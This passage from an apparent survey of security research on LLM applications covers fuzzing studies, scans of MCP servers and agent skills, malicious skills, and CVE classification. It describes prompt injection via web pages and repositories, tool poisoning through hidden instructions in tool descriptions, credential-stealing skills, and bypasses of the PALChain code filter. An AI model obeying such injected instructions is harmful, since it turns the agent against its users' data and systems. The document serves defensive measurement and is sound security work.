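AutoGPT has since limited each download to 100 MB and each working folder to 1 GB, and it now deletes the folder when a task ends. Strict limits can interfere with legitimate tasks. For example, an agent that reviews research papers may need to download a lot of them.

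### Flaws that need several tools

An agent can also create a danger by combining tools that are safe on their own. Suppose a user asks for a patch to fix a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger run code on the user's system through a web page.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for such sequences. It starts from tools that contain a sink and works backwards to find other tools that could supply them with data, directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model then discards sequences that no realistic task would need. In a manual check of 200 sequences, 183 (91.5%) were correct.

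ChainFuzzer's first prompts got the agent to follow the intended sequence in only 27% of runs. ChainFuzzer compares what the agent did with that sequence and repairs the prompt, which raised the rate to 95%. It then tests whether harmful text can travel through the sequence to the sink.

The researchers tested ChainFuzzer on 20 open-source projects with at least 2,000 stars each, running the projects with GPT-5.1. The projects had 998 tools, 199 of which contained a reachable sink. ChainFuzzer reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the projects, and 302 of them (83%) needed more than one tool.

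The 365 flaws are more than ten times as many as AgentFuzz found, but the two counts are not comparable. Only 199 tools contained a reachable sink, so many of the flaws must end at the same tool as another flaw. Fixing one of those tools could remove several vulnerabilities, and a count of tools that need fixing would be much lower.

The evidence for each flaw is also weaker. ChainFuzzer counted the 121 command injections as successes because the harmful text influenced what reached the function that runs commands, and it did not require any visible effect. Running commands is a normal feature of some of these projects, such as the personal assistant OpenClaw. The paper reports no CVEs or developer confirmations.

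In 225 cases the harmful text came from the user. The other 140 were indirect injections, through outside content such as a web page.

GPT-5.1 blocked many straightforward attacks. On a sample of 100 confirmed flaws, the original harmful text worked in 18% of trials, while altered versions worked in 89%. The 89% rate is high partly because the sample included only flaws that ChainFuzzer had already exploited.

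### Static analysis and fuzzing compared

The table brings together the four studies' results.

| Tool | Projects tested | Main selection rules | Projects with a finding | Findings | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaintP2X | 4,772 | Model connection, a sink and 50 stars | 75 (1.6%) | 101 taint paths | 7 confirmed by developers |
| AgentFuzz | 20 | Web service and 1,000 stars | 14 (70%) | 34 flaws | 23 CVEs |
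| AgentDoS | 20 | Web service and active in 2025 | 16 (80%) | 36 flaws | 15 CVEs |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 | Several tools and 2,000 stars | 19 (95%) | 365 flaws | None reported |

Much of the gap between 1.6% and the other rates comes from how the researchers chose projects. TaintP2X scanned any reasonably popular repository that had a model connection and a sink, whether or not the two were related. The fuzzing studies tested agents, which are designed to act on model output.

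The three fuzzing studies also tested many of the same projects. Their samples add up to 60 projects, but only 34 are distinct, and ten appear in all three studies. The high rates therefore partly reflect repeated tests of the same software, including AutoGPT, LangFlow and SuperAGI.

An application that passes one tool's tests may still have a different type of flaw. AgentFuzz and AgentDoS had 13 applications in common, and at least one of the studies found a new flaw in 12 of them. They found seven injection flaws but no denial-of-service flaws in Bisheng, and one denial-of-service flaw but no injection flaws in Dify.

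#### What each method can prove

Static analysis gives the same result whichever model the application uses, so it reports a taint path even if the model refuses every harmful request. But the path may be impossible to exploit, as the low number of confirmed issues suggests. Static analysis also fails to trace data when a program chooses which functions to call at runtime, which is common in agents.

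Fuzzing gives much better evidence that a flaw is exploitable, but only for one version of the software, one model and one test server.

The fuzzers' recall may also be lower than published, because the published figures count only the missed flaws found in a sample. Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 34 of 35 flaws, a recall of 97%. They reviewed 83 of the roughly 800 places that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found one real vulnerability. If the rest are similar, the tool missed about ten, and its recall was closer to 78%. The same calculation for AgentDoS, which missed two in a sample of 103, gives a recall of about 48% instead of the reported 95%. One or two missed flaws are too few for a reliable estimate.

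#### Types of flaw

The choice of sinks affects the vulnerability mix. The table leaves out AgentDoS, which looked only for denial of service.

| Type | TaintP2X | AgentFuzz | ChainFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code or commands | 73% | 53% | 55% |
| Server-side request forgery | 9% | 29% | 27% |
| SQL injection | 1% | 12% | 12% |
| Template injection | None reported | 6% | 6% |
| Reading or writing files | 15% | Not tested | Not tested |
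| Sending data by email | 2% | Not tested | Not tested |

AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer found almost the same mix of vulnerabilities, but this is weak evidence that the mix is typical, because they used the same list of sinks and tested 13 of the same projects. TaintP2X used a longer list that included file operations, which neither fuzzer tested. It found only one SQL injection, which may be an undercount, since it missed three of the seven known SQL injections in its own test.

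#### Why fuzzing covers so few projects

Processing time and model fees are not the main obstacle. AgentFuzz used about three and a half hours of processing time per application and cost at most $6.90 in model fees. At that rate, testing all 4,772 repositories from the TaintP2X scan would cost up to $33,000 and take about 16,500 hours of processing, which researchers could divide among many machines.

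Getting the software to run is the harder part, because someone has to install each application, find where it accepts prompts and add code that records what it does. Luo and colleagues say preparing an agent for AgentDoS takes under ten minutes, but they had chosen agents with a working web service. Many repositories contain libraries, experiments or abandoned code with nothing to attack. When He and colleagues tried AgentFuzz on their 35 known flaws, it could not test 23, mostly because those flaws were in libraries. It found seven of the other 12.

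Fuzzing studies tend to test popular, well-maintained applications, but it is unclear whether this raises or lowers the measured vulnerability rate. AgentFuzz found new flaws in all seven applications with fewer than 10,000 stars, compared with seven of the 13 more popular ones. AgentDoS found the opposite pattern, with flaws in 15 of the 17 applications above 10,000 stars and one of the three below. Popular agents may have more features to attack, but people have also had more time to find and report their flaws.

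## Automatic scans of agent extensions and internet-facing servers

Agents get many of their abilities from third-party add-ons. These are easier to survey than whole applications because most are small, follow a standard format and are listed in public directories. A scanner can often check thousands of them without running them.

An MCP server is a program that gives agents tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A payment company's server, for example, might have one tool for creating invoices and another for issuing refunds. The server sends the agent a description of each tool in ordinary language, which the model uses to choose a tool. Some servers run on the user's computer and others on the internet.

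A skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular task, sometimes with scripts for the agent to run. Anthropic added skills to its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025, and competing agents use the same format. The scripts usually run with all the permissions of the person who installed the skill.

An extension may contain an accidental flaw, or its author may have written it to steal data. A flawed extension needs fixing and a malicious one needs removing, but scanners look for many of the same signs in both, and some published rates count them together.

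### MCP servers

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 open-source MCP servers from Anthropic's list and GitHub. Their security scan excluded servers with fewer than ten stars, which left only 583.

SonarQube, a general tool for checking code, flagged 42 of the 583 (7.2%). Half of these had exposed credentials, such as an access key left in the code. SonarQube flagged none of the 61 official servers, which companies maintain for their own products.

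The researchers also looked for tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model. They had to install and configure each server for this test, so they took a random sample of 83 and managed to scan 73. A specialised scanner, mcp-scan, flagged four of them (5.5%). With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills, quotes the 5.5% without mentioning the sample size.

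Hasan and colleagues checked 25 of SonarQube's security alerts by hand, but only to confirm that they had categorized the alerts correctly. They do not report how many alerts were real, or whether anyone had planted the suspicious tool descriptions. The scanner used on those descriptions reads nothing else, so it missed some risks, such as a server that needed access to a user's entire disk just to work with Apple Notes.

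In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) gathered addresses from 11 sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 MCP servers running on the internet and tested 414 of them. According to Padilla, earlier surveys were larger but less direct: one analysed 67,057 directory entries without contacting any servers, and another contacted 7,973 servers but checked only their access controls.

He found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including SQL injection and server-side request forgery. They affected at most 16% of the servers tested, since some servers may have had several. The strength of the evidence varies. In one case of request forgery, a server took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of the usual 0.3, which suggests it had tried to reach an internal address. A delay is weaker evidence than the incoming connection that LLMSmith's network test required.

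Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a common system for controlling access. The protocol makes OAuth optional, and a server that only provides public information may not need it, so this figure is not a vulnerability rate.

Many MCP servers may have few or no users. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects and classed over half as abandoned or of low value. But counting only popular servers would not necessarily produce a lower vulnerability rate. In *Stars Don't Save You*, the security company TrendAI analysed 9,695 servers and found that neither popularity nor a "verified" badge reliably indicated security.

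### Risky patterns in skills

Four large surveys of skills report very different rates, mainly because they counted different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* covers risky patterns of any kind. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted only skills they confirmed were malicious. Yi Liu, who led the HouYi study, is a first author of both papers.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) and *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compared the results of different scanners. ClawHub is a marketplace for OpenClaw skills.

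| Survey | Skills collected or analysed | What the rate counts | Rate | Checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Any risky pattern | 26.1% | 200 skills, plus the 87 highest-risk ones |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious skills | 0.16% | 762 skills |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 | Alerts from marketplaces' own scanners | 6.0% to 46.8% | 18 code repositories |
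| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | "Suspicious" or "malicious" verdicts from ClawHub | 38.1% | No human labels released |

Liu, Wang and colleagues collected agent skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. Their tool, SkillScan, first searched each skill for suspicious code and wording, such as commands that read passwords or instructions to ignore the user. This produced 12,847 candidates, of which 8,126 remained after Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed them.

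#### How much false alarms matter

To measure SkillScan's accuracy, two researchers labelled 200 skills without seeing its results. SkillScan flagged 60, of which 52 were vulnerable, giving a precision of 86.7%. It missed another 11 vulnerable skills, so its recall was 82.5%.

If the 86.7% precision held for all 8,126 flagged skills, the share of skills that are vulnerable would fall from 26.1% to 22.6%. The precision figure is uncertain because it depends on only 60 flagged skills. Precision could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 93%, which would put the rate between 20% and 24%. The paper gives a narrower margin of 4.7 percentage points either way, but that margin fits a sample of 200 rather than 60.

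This adjustment removes false alarms without adding the skills that SkillScan missed. A standard formula corrects for both:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity, the share of harmless skills that the tool does not flag, was 94.2% in the sample. The corrected rate is 26.5%, almost the same as the original, because false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. After allowing for sampling error and variation in the model's answers, the researchers estimate the true rate at 23% to 30%.

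The definition of a vulnerability affects the rate more than these errors do. About half the flagged skills, or 12.8% of all skills, had only low-severity problems. A typical one is an unpinned dependency, where the skill uses outside software without specifying a version. An attacker who takes over that software could release a harmful update, but the skill itself may be harmless. Excluding skills with only low-severity problems would lower the rate to 13.3%. SkillScan found prompt injection patterns in only 0.7% of skills.

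A high-severity alert also doesn't show that the skill's author meant harm. Liu, Wang and colleagues classed 5.2% of skills as high severity and said the patterns in them strongly suggested malicious intent. But when they reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in only 23.

#### When scanners disagree

A legitimate skill can do almost exactly what a malicious one does. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of skills for researchers, many of which must read the user's access key for an online service and send it to that service. Three of the scanner's rules flagged this as possible data theft.

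Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 72% of these alerts came from a single scanner, and all five agreed on only 33. In a wider set from the same marketplace, 19% of skills had at least one alert, but 46% of repositories contained a skill with an alert, because many repositories hold several.

Koc and colleagues found similarly little agreement between three scanners on ClawHub. This is partly because VirusTotal looks for known malware in a skill's files, while SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and permissions. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub labelled malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14, but SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the much larger group labelled suspicious.

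These figures do not show which scanner is more accurate, because a language model that had seen the scanners' results made nearly all of ClawHub's decisions. The researchers work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

Holzbauer and colleagues also tested whether flagged skills still looked suspicious when evaluated with the rest of their code repositories. They evaluated a random sample of 2,887 pairs of skills and repositories, drawn from skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 review had rated as risky. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious. Because the sample included only flagged skills, this percentage is not an estimate for all 238,180 skills.

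The result suggests that most alerts were false but is not conclusive. The review covered at most three code files per repository, and an attacker could write a repository to match a malicious skill. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged them all harmless, but with a sample that small, up to about 18% of the repositories could still be harmful.

### Deliberately malicious skills

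Liu, Chen and colleagues required much stronger evidence before calling a skill malicious. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026, and an automatic scan flagged 4,287. They ran each flagged skill in an isolated container with fake passwords and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, such as by sending a fake password to an outside server.

Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. The marketplaces removed all 157. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools for tasks such as security testing or managing passwords.

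The resulting rate of 0.16% is a lower bound. The researchers reviewed a tenth of the flagged skills they had not confirmed as malicious and found that 1.9% of that sample was malicious. At that rate, they missed about 80 in total, which would raise the overall figure to 0.24%. Most of the others contained triggers that did not go off during the 60-second test, so it is unclear what they would have done. The first scan could also have failed to flag some malicious skills.

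When malicious skills are this rare, even a fairly good scanner produces mostly false alarms. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on 140 skills. The scanner caught 73 of the 80 malicious ones but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. Most of its alerts were still correct because more than half the skills in that test were malicious.

On Skills.sh, a real marketplace, Holzbauer and colleagues found by contrast that Cisco's scanner flagged 14% of the skills it checked. If 0.16% of the skills there are malicious, at most about one in 90 flagged skills is malicious, even if the scanner misses none.

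Rates of malicious skills can also change quickly, because one attacker can publish many copies. A single attacker was responsible for 54% of the 157 confirmed cases. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% used the same trick of asking the user or agent to install a fake software prerequisite. Most came from a few large campaigns.

This may help explain why ClawHub judged only 0.3% of skills malicious in the May 2026 data, while an earlier audit of ClawHub by Koi Research, described by Koc and colleagues, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. The marketplace may also have removed many malicious skills between the two reviews, and the reviews used different methods.

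A harmless skill can become malicious later. Some marketplaces only link to code on GitHub, and Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that linked to seven abandoned repositories. An attacker could have registered the old account names and replaced the code, so the researchers reserved the names. A scan of the skills' contents would not have revealed this risk.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) therefore argues for measuring a skill author's intent separately from the harm the skill could do. A skill that can delete files may be well made and written in good faith, yet still cause damage if a prompt injection takes control of the agent using it.

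### Known flaws across the software stack

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, first collected known vulnerabilities and then searched the internet for servers that might have them. All five authors also worked on TaintP2X.

Researchers chose 567 popular open-source projects used to build or run language models and their applications, from training software to chat interfaces. They gathered 4,157 vulnerability reports from CVE records, GitHub advisories, the bounty platform huntr and four security companies. After removing duplicates, irrelevant reports and those from before ChatGPT's release, they reviewed the remaining 597 by hand and kept 529, which affected 77 projects.

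| Root cause | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 121 | 22.9% |
| Ordinary injection flaws | 91 | 17.2% |
| Faulty access control | 76 | 14.4% |
| Other ordinary flaws | 143 | 27.0% |
| Unsafe handling of model files, prompt templates or data | 54 | 10.2% |
| Failure to check a model's output | 24 | 4.5% |
| Other flaws specific to language models | 20 | 3.8% |

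The 24 flaws in checking a model's output are the closest match to those that LLMSmith and TaintP2X looked for. Eleven of them led to code injection and five to injected database commands. These 24 flaws make up a small share of the total partly because the study covers much other software. For example, 28 flaws involved model files that could run an attacker's code when a program loaded them, an attack that doesn't involve prompts.

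Huntr supplied 348 of the 529 vulnerabilities, although some of those 348 also appeared in other databases. The mix of vulnerabilities therefore partly reflects what huntr's users chose to look for.

#### Matching a version number to a flaw

Wang and colleagues judged that attackers could exploit 233 of the vulnerabilities over a network. These affected 21 projects. They looked for public servers running the projects in four steps:

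1. **Recognise the software.** Web software often has a distinctive page title or icon. The researchers searched for these on FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected services, and found 353,211 matches.
2. **Check that the service is running.** They contacted each address, and 63,243 services (17.9%) responded.
3. **Find the version.** Many programs report their version number on a particular page or include it in the code of their home page.
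4. **Compare it with the advisories.** If an advisory covers every version up to 1.4 and a server reports version 1.3, the server counts as affected.

By this measure, 28,870 of the 63,243 services (45.6%) had at least one known vulnerability. The rate varied greatly between products.

| Software | Purpose | Services that responded | Affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dify | Building LLM applications | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |
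| Open WebUI | Chat interface | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
| Ollama | Running models | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |
| Gradio | Web interfaces for models | 5,150 | 454 | 9% |
| RAGFlow | Answering questions from documents | 1,535 | 1,288 | 84% |
| The other 16 projects | Various | 16,505 | 688 | 4% |

Three products, Dify, Open WebUI and Ollama, account for 92% of the affected services. Without them, the overall rate would fall from 45.6% to 10%. The 45.6% therefore mostly reflects how often people who run a few popular products leave old versions online. It is not an estimate for all LLM-integrated applications, because the researchers searched only for software that already had a known vulnerability of this kind.

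#### Why a match does not prove that an attack would work

Wang and colleagues do not report trying to exploit any of the services, which would have meant attacking other people's servers. They acknowledge that their method may have misidentified some software or versions.

Even when a scan identifies the version correctly, the server may not be exploitable. The flaw may be in a feature that the owner has turned off, an attacker may need an account, or another program in front of the server may block the harmful request. More than 70% of the matches involved vulnerabilities rated high or critical, but those ratings come from the advisories and do not reflect each server's settings.

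Some owners also backport security fixes, which means applying them without upgrading to a new version. Their servers may still report the old version number, so a scan will count them as vulnerable. Other servers may be honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract and study attackers, and these may be configured to report an old, vulnerable version. Holzbauer and colleagues mention a honeypot that recorded attacks on OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues don't estimate how many of the 28,870 services fall into either group.

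Other errors make the count too low. An internet scan can't reach applications inside a company's private network, or MCP servers that run only on a user's computer. It may also miss services that don't show their version number. A chatbot's web page usually doesn't show which version of LlamaIndex the chatbot uses, so this method would rarely find the text-to-SQL flaw in a finished application.

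Lists of servers also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 MCP servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of tests, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. He attributes this to developers putting servers online without a security review, but some may have been short-lived experiments.

Version matching can find only flaws that someone has already recorded, so it would miss the AgentDoS findings that never received a CVE.

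## What security advisories and CVE records contain

Three academic groups have collected published flaws in LLM software and sorted them by hand. Shifat and colleagues used GitHub's security advisories, and Shen and colleagues used flaws reported in 50 popular agent applications. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) used records for 230 AI software components. All three groups found that most recorded flaws are ordinary software flaws, but their figures for how many depend on a language model differ widely.

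### GitHub advisories with two sets of labels

Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "openai" and "langchain", and found 295. Some had little to do with language models, so the researchers checked whether each of the 133 affected packages would lose its purpose without one. They found that 84 would, and these accounted for 226 advisories. Another 16 packages, such as the database Milvus, can work without a language model but are often part of LLM systems, and these accounted for 34 advisories.

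The most common CWE types among the 295 advisories were code injection (24), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization (22), in which a program rebuilds stored objects from data an attacker may have altered. SQL injection appeared in 11. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them.

Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because advisory writers choose from existing CWE types and could easily classify a new kind of flaw as an old one.

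The researchers then took a random sample of 100 of the 260 advisories on relevant packages and added OWASP's categories for LLM applications. Two researchers labelled each advisory independently, then resolved their disagreements. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| OWASP category | Meaning | Advisories out of 100 |
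|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Risk from third-party models, data, tools or packages | 44 |
| Excessive agency | The model has too much freedom or too many permissions | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data leaks out | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests use up computing resources or money | 17 |
| Improper output handling | Software uses the model's output without checking it | 12 |
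| Data and model poisoning | An attacker alters training or stored data | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in how a system stores text for searching | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | Hidden instructions leak out | 0 |
| Misinformation | The model gives false but credible answers | 0 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories received more than one OWASP label.

The code injection flaw in spacy-llm has a label from each set, and both are correct because they describe different aspects of it. GitHub's CWE label identifies the programming mistake, which lets an attacker who controls a prompt template run code on the server. Shifat and colleagues added the supply chain label because the mistake is in a package that other developers build into their own LLM systems.

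In another advisory, an attacker's prompt could change the values a model passed to a tool. No code checked those values, and the tool used them in a command. The researchers labelled this prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency, a combination that appeared seven times in the sample. At least 13 of the 18 prompt injection advisories also had one of the other two labels, so prompt injection was usually only the first step in the attack.

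The supply chain figure is harder to interpret. Every advisory in the sample concerned a package that other developers can install, so the label could arguably apply to nearly all of them. The 44 advisories with this label had 37 different CWE types, ranging from missing login checks to SQL injection, so readers can infer little from it about what went wrong.

The 18% for prompt injection is more informative, although the true share among the 260 advisories could plausibly be from 13% to 25%. No leaked prompts appeared, probably because people rarely report them, since the tests on live applications found such leaks in almost every application.

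### CWE-1426 and CWE-1427

In the CWE catalogue, CWE-1427 covers prompt injection and CWE-1426 covers unchecked model output. MITRE classes CWE-1427 as a kind of command injection because the prompt works like a command to the model.

MITRE's example is a chatbot that explains the difference between two CWE entries. The user is supposed to type two entry numbers, but the program accepts any text, so a user can add a request for a poem about parrots. The developer can fix this by accepting only entry numbers. This fix doesn't work for most chatbots because they have to accept ordinary sentences.

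MITRE advises analysts to consider a different CWE if the main problem is jailbreaking, or if the program wrongly trusted text from an outside source. The second exception could cover many indirect prompt injections.

Analysts do not always make that distinction. GCVE lists a flaw in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, that let an attacker hide prompt templates in a code repository. When a user opened the repository, the attacker's text replaced the AI assistant's instructions, which could lead to stolen data or unauthorised commands. The record describes this as indirect prompt injection and classifies it under both CWE-1427 and CWE-829, an older type for software that loads functions from an untrusted source.

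CWE-1426 is very broad. Its definition refers to the intended security, content or privacy policy, so it could cover a chatbot that shows offensive text as well as one that sends a destructive command to a database. This may be partly why MITRE prefers more specific types.

A single attack can involve several weakness types. One of MITRE's examples is a library that writes SQL and draws charts of the results. A prompt injection (CWE-1427) made the model write an attacker's Python code instead of code for a chart, and the library ran it (CWE-94, code injection). If an analyst records only CWE-94, the recorded type doesn't show that a model was involved.

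In April 2026 MITRE published a list of 17 weakness types that matter for AI products. Four are specific to AI, including CWE-1426 and CWE-1427, and the other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses. The list treats "excessive agency" as another name for the old problem of running software with unnecessary privileges. It leaves out SQL injection, the type CISA assigned to the LlamaIndex flaw. In its notes, MITRE says that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from common weaknesses, which agrees with what Shifat and colleagues found.

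Analysts rarely use CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 records under it in November 2026. The whole CVE list had about 327,000 records earlier that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). If 18% of the 260 advisories studied by Shifat and colleagues involved prompt injection, that is about 47 in roughly a year. Even allowing for advisories that have no CVE, CWE-1427 seems to be missing from many prompt injection records.

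The newest of the 29 records covers a prompt leak in OpsTree REMS, where a logged-in user could get the chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. Prompt leaking can therefore receive a CVE, even though Shifat and colleagues found no examples. Another record under the same MITRE entry covers a flaw in the software development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue.

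### How many recorded flaws need a model?

Shen and colleagues looked for flaws in CVE records, GitHub advisories and GitHub issues. Issues are public pages where people report problems to a project, and they were useful because developers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory.

The researchers replaced the official CWE labels with 14 types of their own because some labels were missing, overlapping or wrong. One record, for example, classed a code injection as missing authorisation. Of the 221 flaws, 48 were code injections, 39 were path traversals and 35 were faults in login or access controls. Code injections were also the most severe, with an average CVSS score of 9.24, compared with 7.89 for all the flaws.

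Shen and colleagues call a flaw agent-specific if an attacker must use a component that ordinary applications lack: the prompt system, the model, or the part that retrieves text from documents. The table shows where the flaws arose.

| Part of the application | All flaws | Agent-specific |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | 95 | 0 |
| Tools, such as database access | 68 | 52 |
| Display of results in a browser | 29 | 3 |
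| Document retrieval | 12 | 12 |
| Parser for the model's replies | 7 | 7 |
| Prompt system | 5 | 5 |
| Model connection | 3 | 3 |
| Outside the application | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **221** | **82 (37.1%)** |

The 52 tool flaws and the LlamaIndex text-to-SQL flaw were all caused by unchecked model output, the most common cause in the study.

Some of the other agent-specific flaws don't depend on the model's output. A LlamaIndex document search component pasted the user's search text directly into a database query. This is a traditional SQL injection, and it counts as agent-specific only because the component retrieves documents for a model. Similarly, a LangChain component followed links in a website's list of pages, so an attacker who controlled the list could make the component fetch pages from a company's internal network.

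A narrower count would include only flaws in which the model's output causes the harm. Adding the tool, parser and browser cases gives 62 flaws, or 28% of the total.

#### A stricter definition

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* bases its dataset, LiLCVE, on the distinction between LLM-in-the-loop and LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities. An attacker can exploit an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability only with the model's involvement, whereas an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability is an ordinary flaw in software that people use with language models.

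The researchers took 230 components listed on the bounty platform huntr and matched their names against the field for affected software in three vulnerability databases, rather than searching descriptions for keywords. This produced 3,790 records, or 2,888 after merging duplicates, so adding the databases together would have inflated the total by almost a third.

The first version of the paper classified 205 of these as LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, using a broad definition in which the model could be the attacker's way in, a link in the attack or the target. The revised version from July 2026 lists 116 vulnerabilities, of which 41 are LLM-in-the-loop and 75 are LLM-ecosystem.

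The stricter definition probably explains only part of the drop. The researchers use the dataset to test automatic repair tools, so they need flaws they can reproduce, and they could reproduce only 101 of the 205 in the first version. For the same reason, the ratio of 41 to 75 does not show how common the two kinds are.

| Study | What the flaw must involve | Flaws | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
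| Shen and colleagues | A component found only in agents | 82 of 221 | 37.1% |
| Shen and colleagues | Unchecked model output passed to a tool | 52 of 221 | 23.5% |
| Shifat and colleagues | Prompt injection | 18 of 100 | 18% |
| LLM-in-the-loop study, first version | The model as way in, link or target | 205 of 2,888 | 7.1% |
| LLM-in-the-loop study, revised | An attack that needs the model | 41 of 2,888 | 1.4% |

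The choice of software also affects these shares. Shen and colleagues chose agents, which routinely act on a model's output. The 230 components include general tools for data science and machine learning, many of which have no connection to a language model.

Flaws that need the model seem to be unusually severe. In the revised dataset, 51.2% of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities are critical (a CVSS score of at least 9). Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 66%. The paper's abstract and main text give different figures for how this compares with other flaws, so the size of the gap is unclear. In the first version, which used the broader definition, 23.4% were critical.

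One likely explanation is that a model's output is most dangerous when it reaches a function that runs code, and flaws that allow this get high scores. This doesn't show that adding a model makes an ordinary flaw more severe.

When sorting records, the LLM-in-the-loop researchers could each read about 100 per day. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, instead used a group of AI agents to sort CVEs from 2021 to 2025, separating attacks on AI from flaws in the AI supply chain and from unrelated records.

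### Fixes that did not work

Shen and colleagues also checked how developers responded to reports of the 221 flaws. Developers acted on 133 of them (60.2%) within 60 days and took a median of 11 days to do so, but a quick response did not always remove the problem.

| Outcome | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Attackers can no longer exploit the flaw | 104 |
| Safe only if users configure the software correctly | 12 |
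| Still exploitable after an attempted fix | 43 |
| Developers acknowledged the risk but did nothing | 10 |
| Developers ignored or disputed the report | 52 |

The researchers count the first two groups as successes, so by their measure 73% of the 159 attempted fixes worked. 65% of the attempted fixes made the flaw impossible to exploit under any settings, and these cover 47% of all 221 flaws.

Flaws in which model output reached a tool were much harder to fix. After an attempted fix, 24 of these 52 flaws (46%) remained exploitable, compared with 19 of the other 169 (11%).

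Developers most often responded to all types of flaw by filtering out dangerous input or output. Incomplete filters accounted for 24 of the 43 failed fixes. In another 17 cases, developers only published a warning or moved the code into a package labelled experimental.

PALChain, a LangChain module, answered questions by running Python code written by a model. After a CVE in 2023, the developers banned certain functions. Researchers found another function that did the same job, so the developers banned that too. Researchers then bypassed the new filter using Python features that let a program inspect itself. The developers added more bans but eventually acknowledged that a list of forbidden code could never guarantee safety. They moved PALChain to an experimental package.

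A list of permitted code would have been safer but would have limited what PALChain could do. Many agent developers now offer another option, which is to run the code in an isolated container. Shen and colleagues point out that creating a container for every session is expensive for a service with millions of users. A container also doesn't help when the agent's job is to change a real database.

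AI coding agents face the same difficulty in repairing these flaws. In the first version of the LLM-in-the-loop study, researchers gave 101 flaws to five agents and had five people check every patch. The best agent, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, correctly repaired 54 flaws (53%). No agent repaired more than eight (29%) of the 28 prompt-related flaws. Newer models may do better.

Most of the patches that failed these checks either left the software open to attack or broke a useful feature. One patch for Vanna, a library for asking questions of databases, blocked the attacker's code but also stopped Vanna from drawing ordinary charts.

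### Why developers decline to fix flaws

Developers acknowledged ten flaws but did not fix them, and most of these involved model output reaching a tool. Shen and colleagues read the developers' comments to find out why the flaws remained unfixed.

A developer of Langflow, a tool for building agents, argued that even a sandbox would not stop a determined attacker, because there are too many ways to escape one. The developer thought that whoever runs Langflow should know the risk and not let clients run code.

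MetaGPT's developers replied that there is always a trade-off between security and functionality. MetaGPT writes software and runs it to check that it works. If a user asks for a program that cleans up old files, MetaGPT may need to delete files to test it, so banning deletion would prevent a legitimate use.

LlamaIndex argues that application developers must make text-to-SQL safe. This argument has some merit, since LlamaIndex cannot know what permissions a company will give its database account. But Shen and colleagues doubt that users know enough to choose safe settings, and a warning in the documentation doesn't protect a company that hasn't read it.

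LlamaIndex's policy also generally rules out bounties and CVEs for SQL flaws, although a project has the final say on its bounties but not on CVEs.

### Who decides what gets a CVE?

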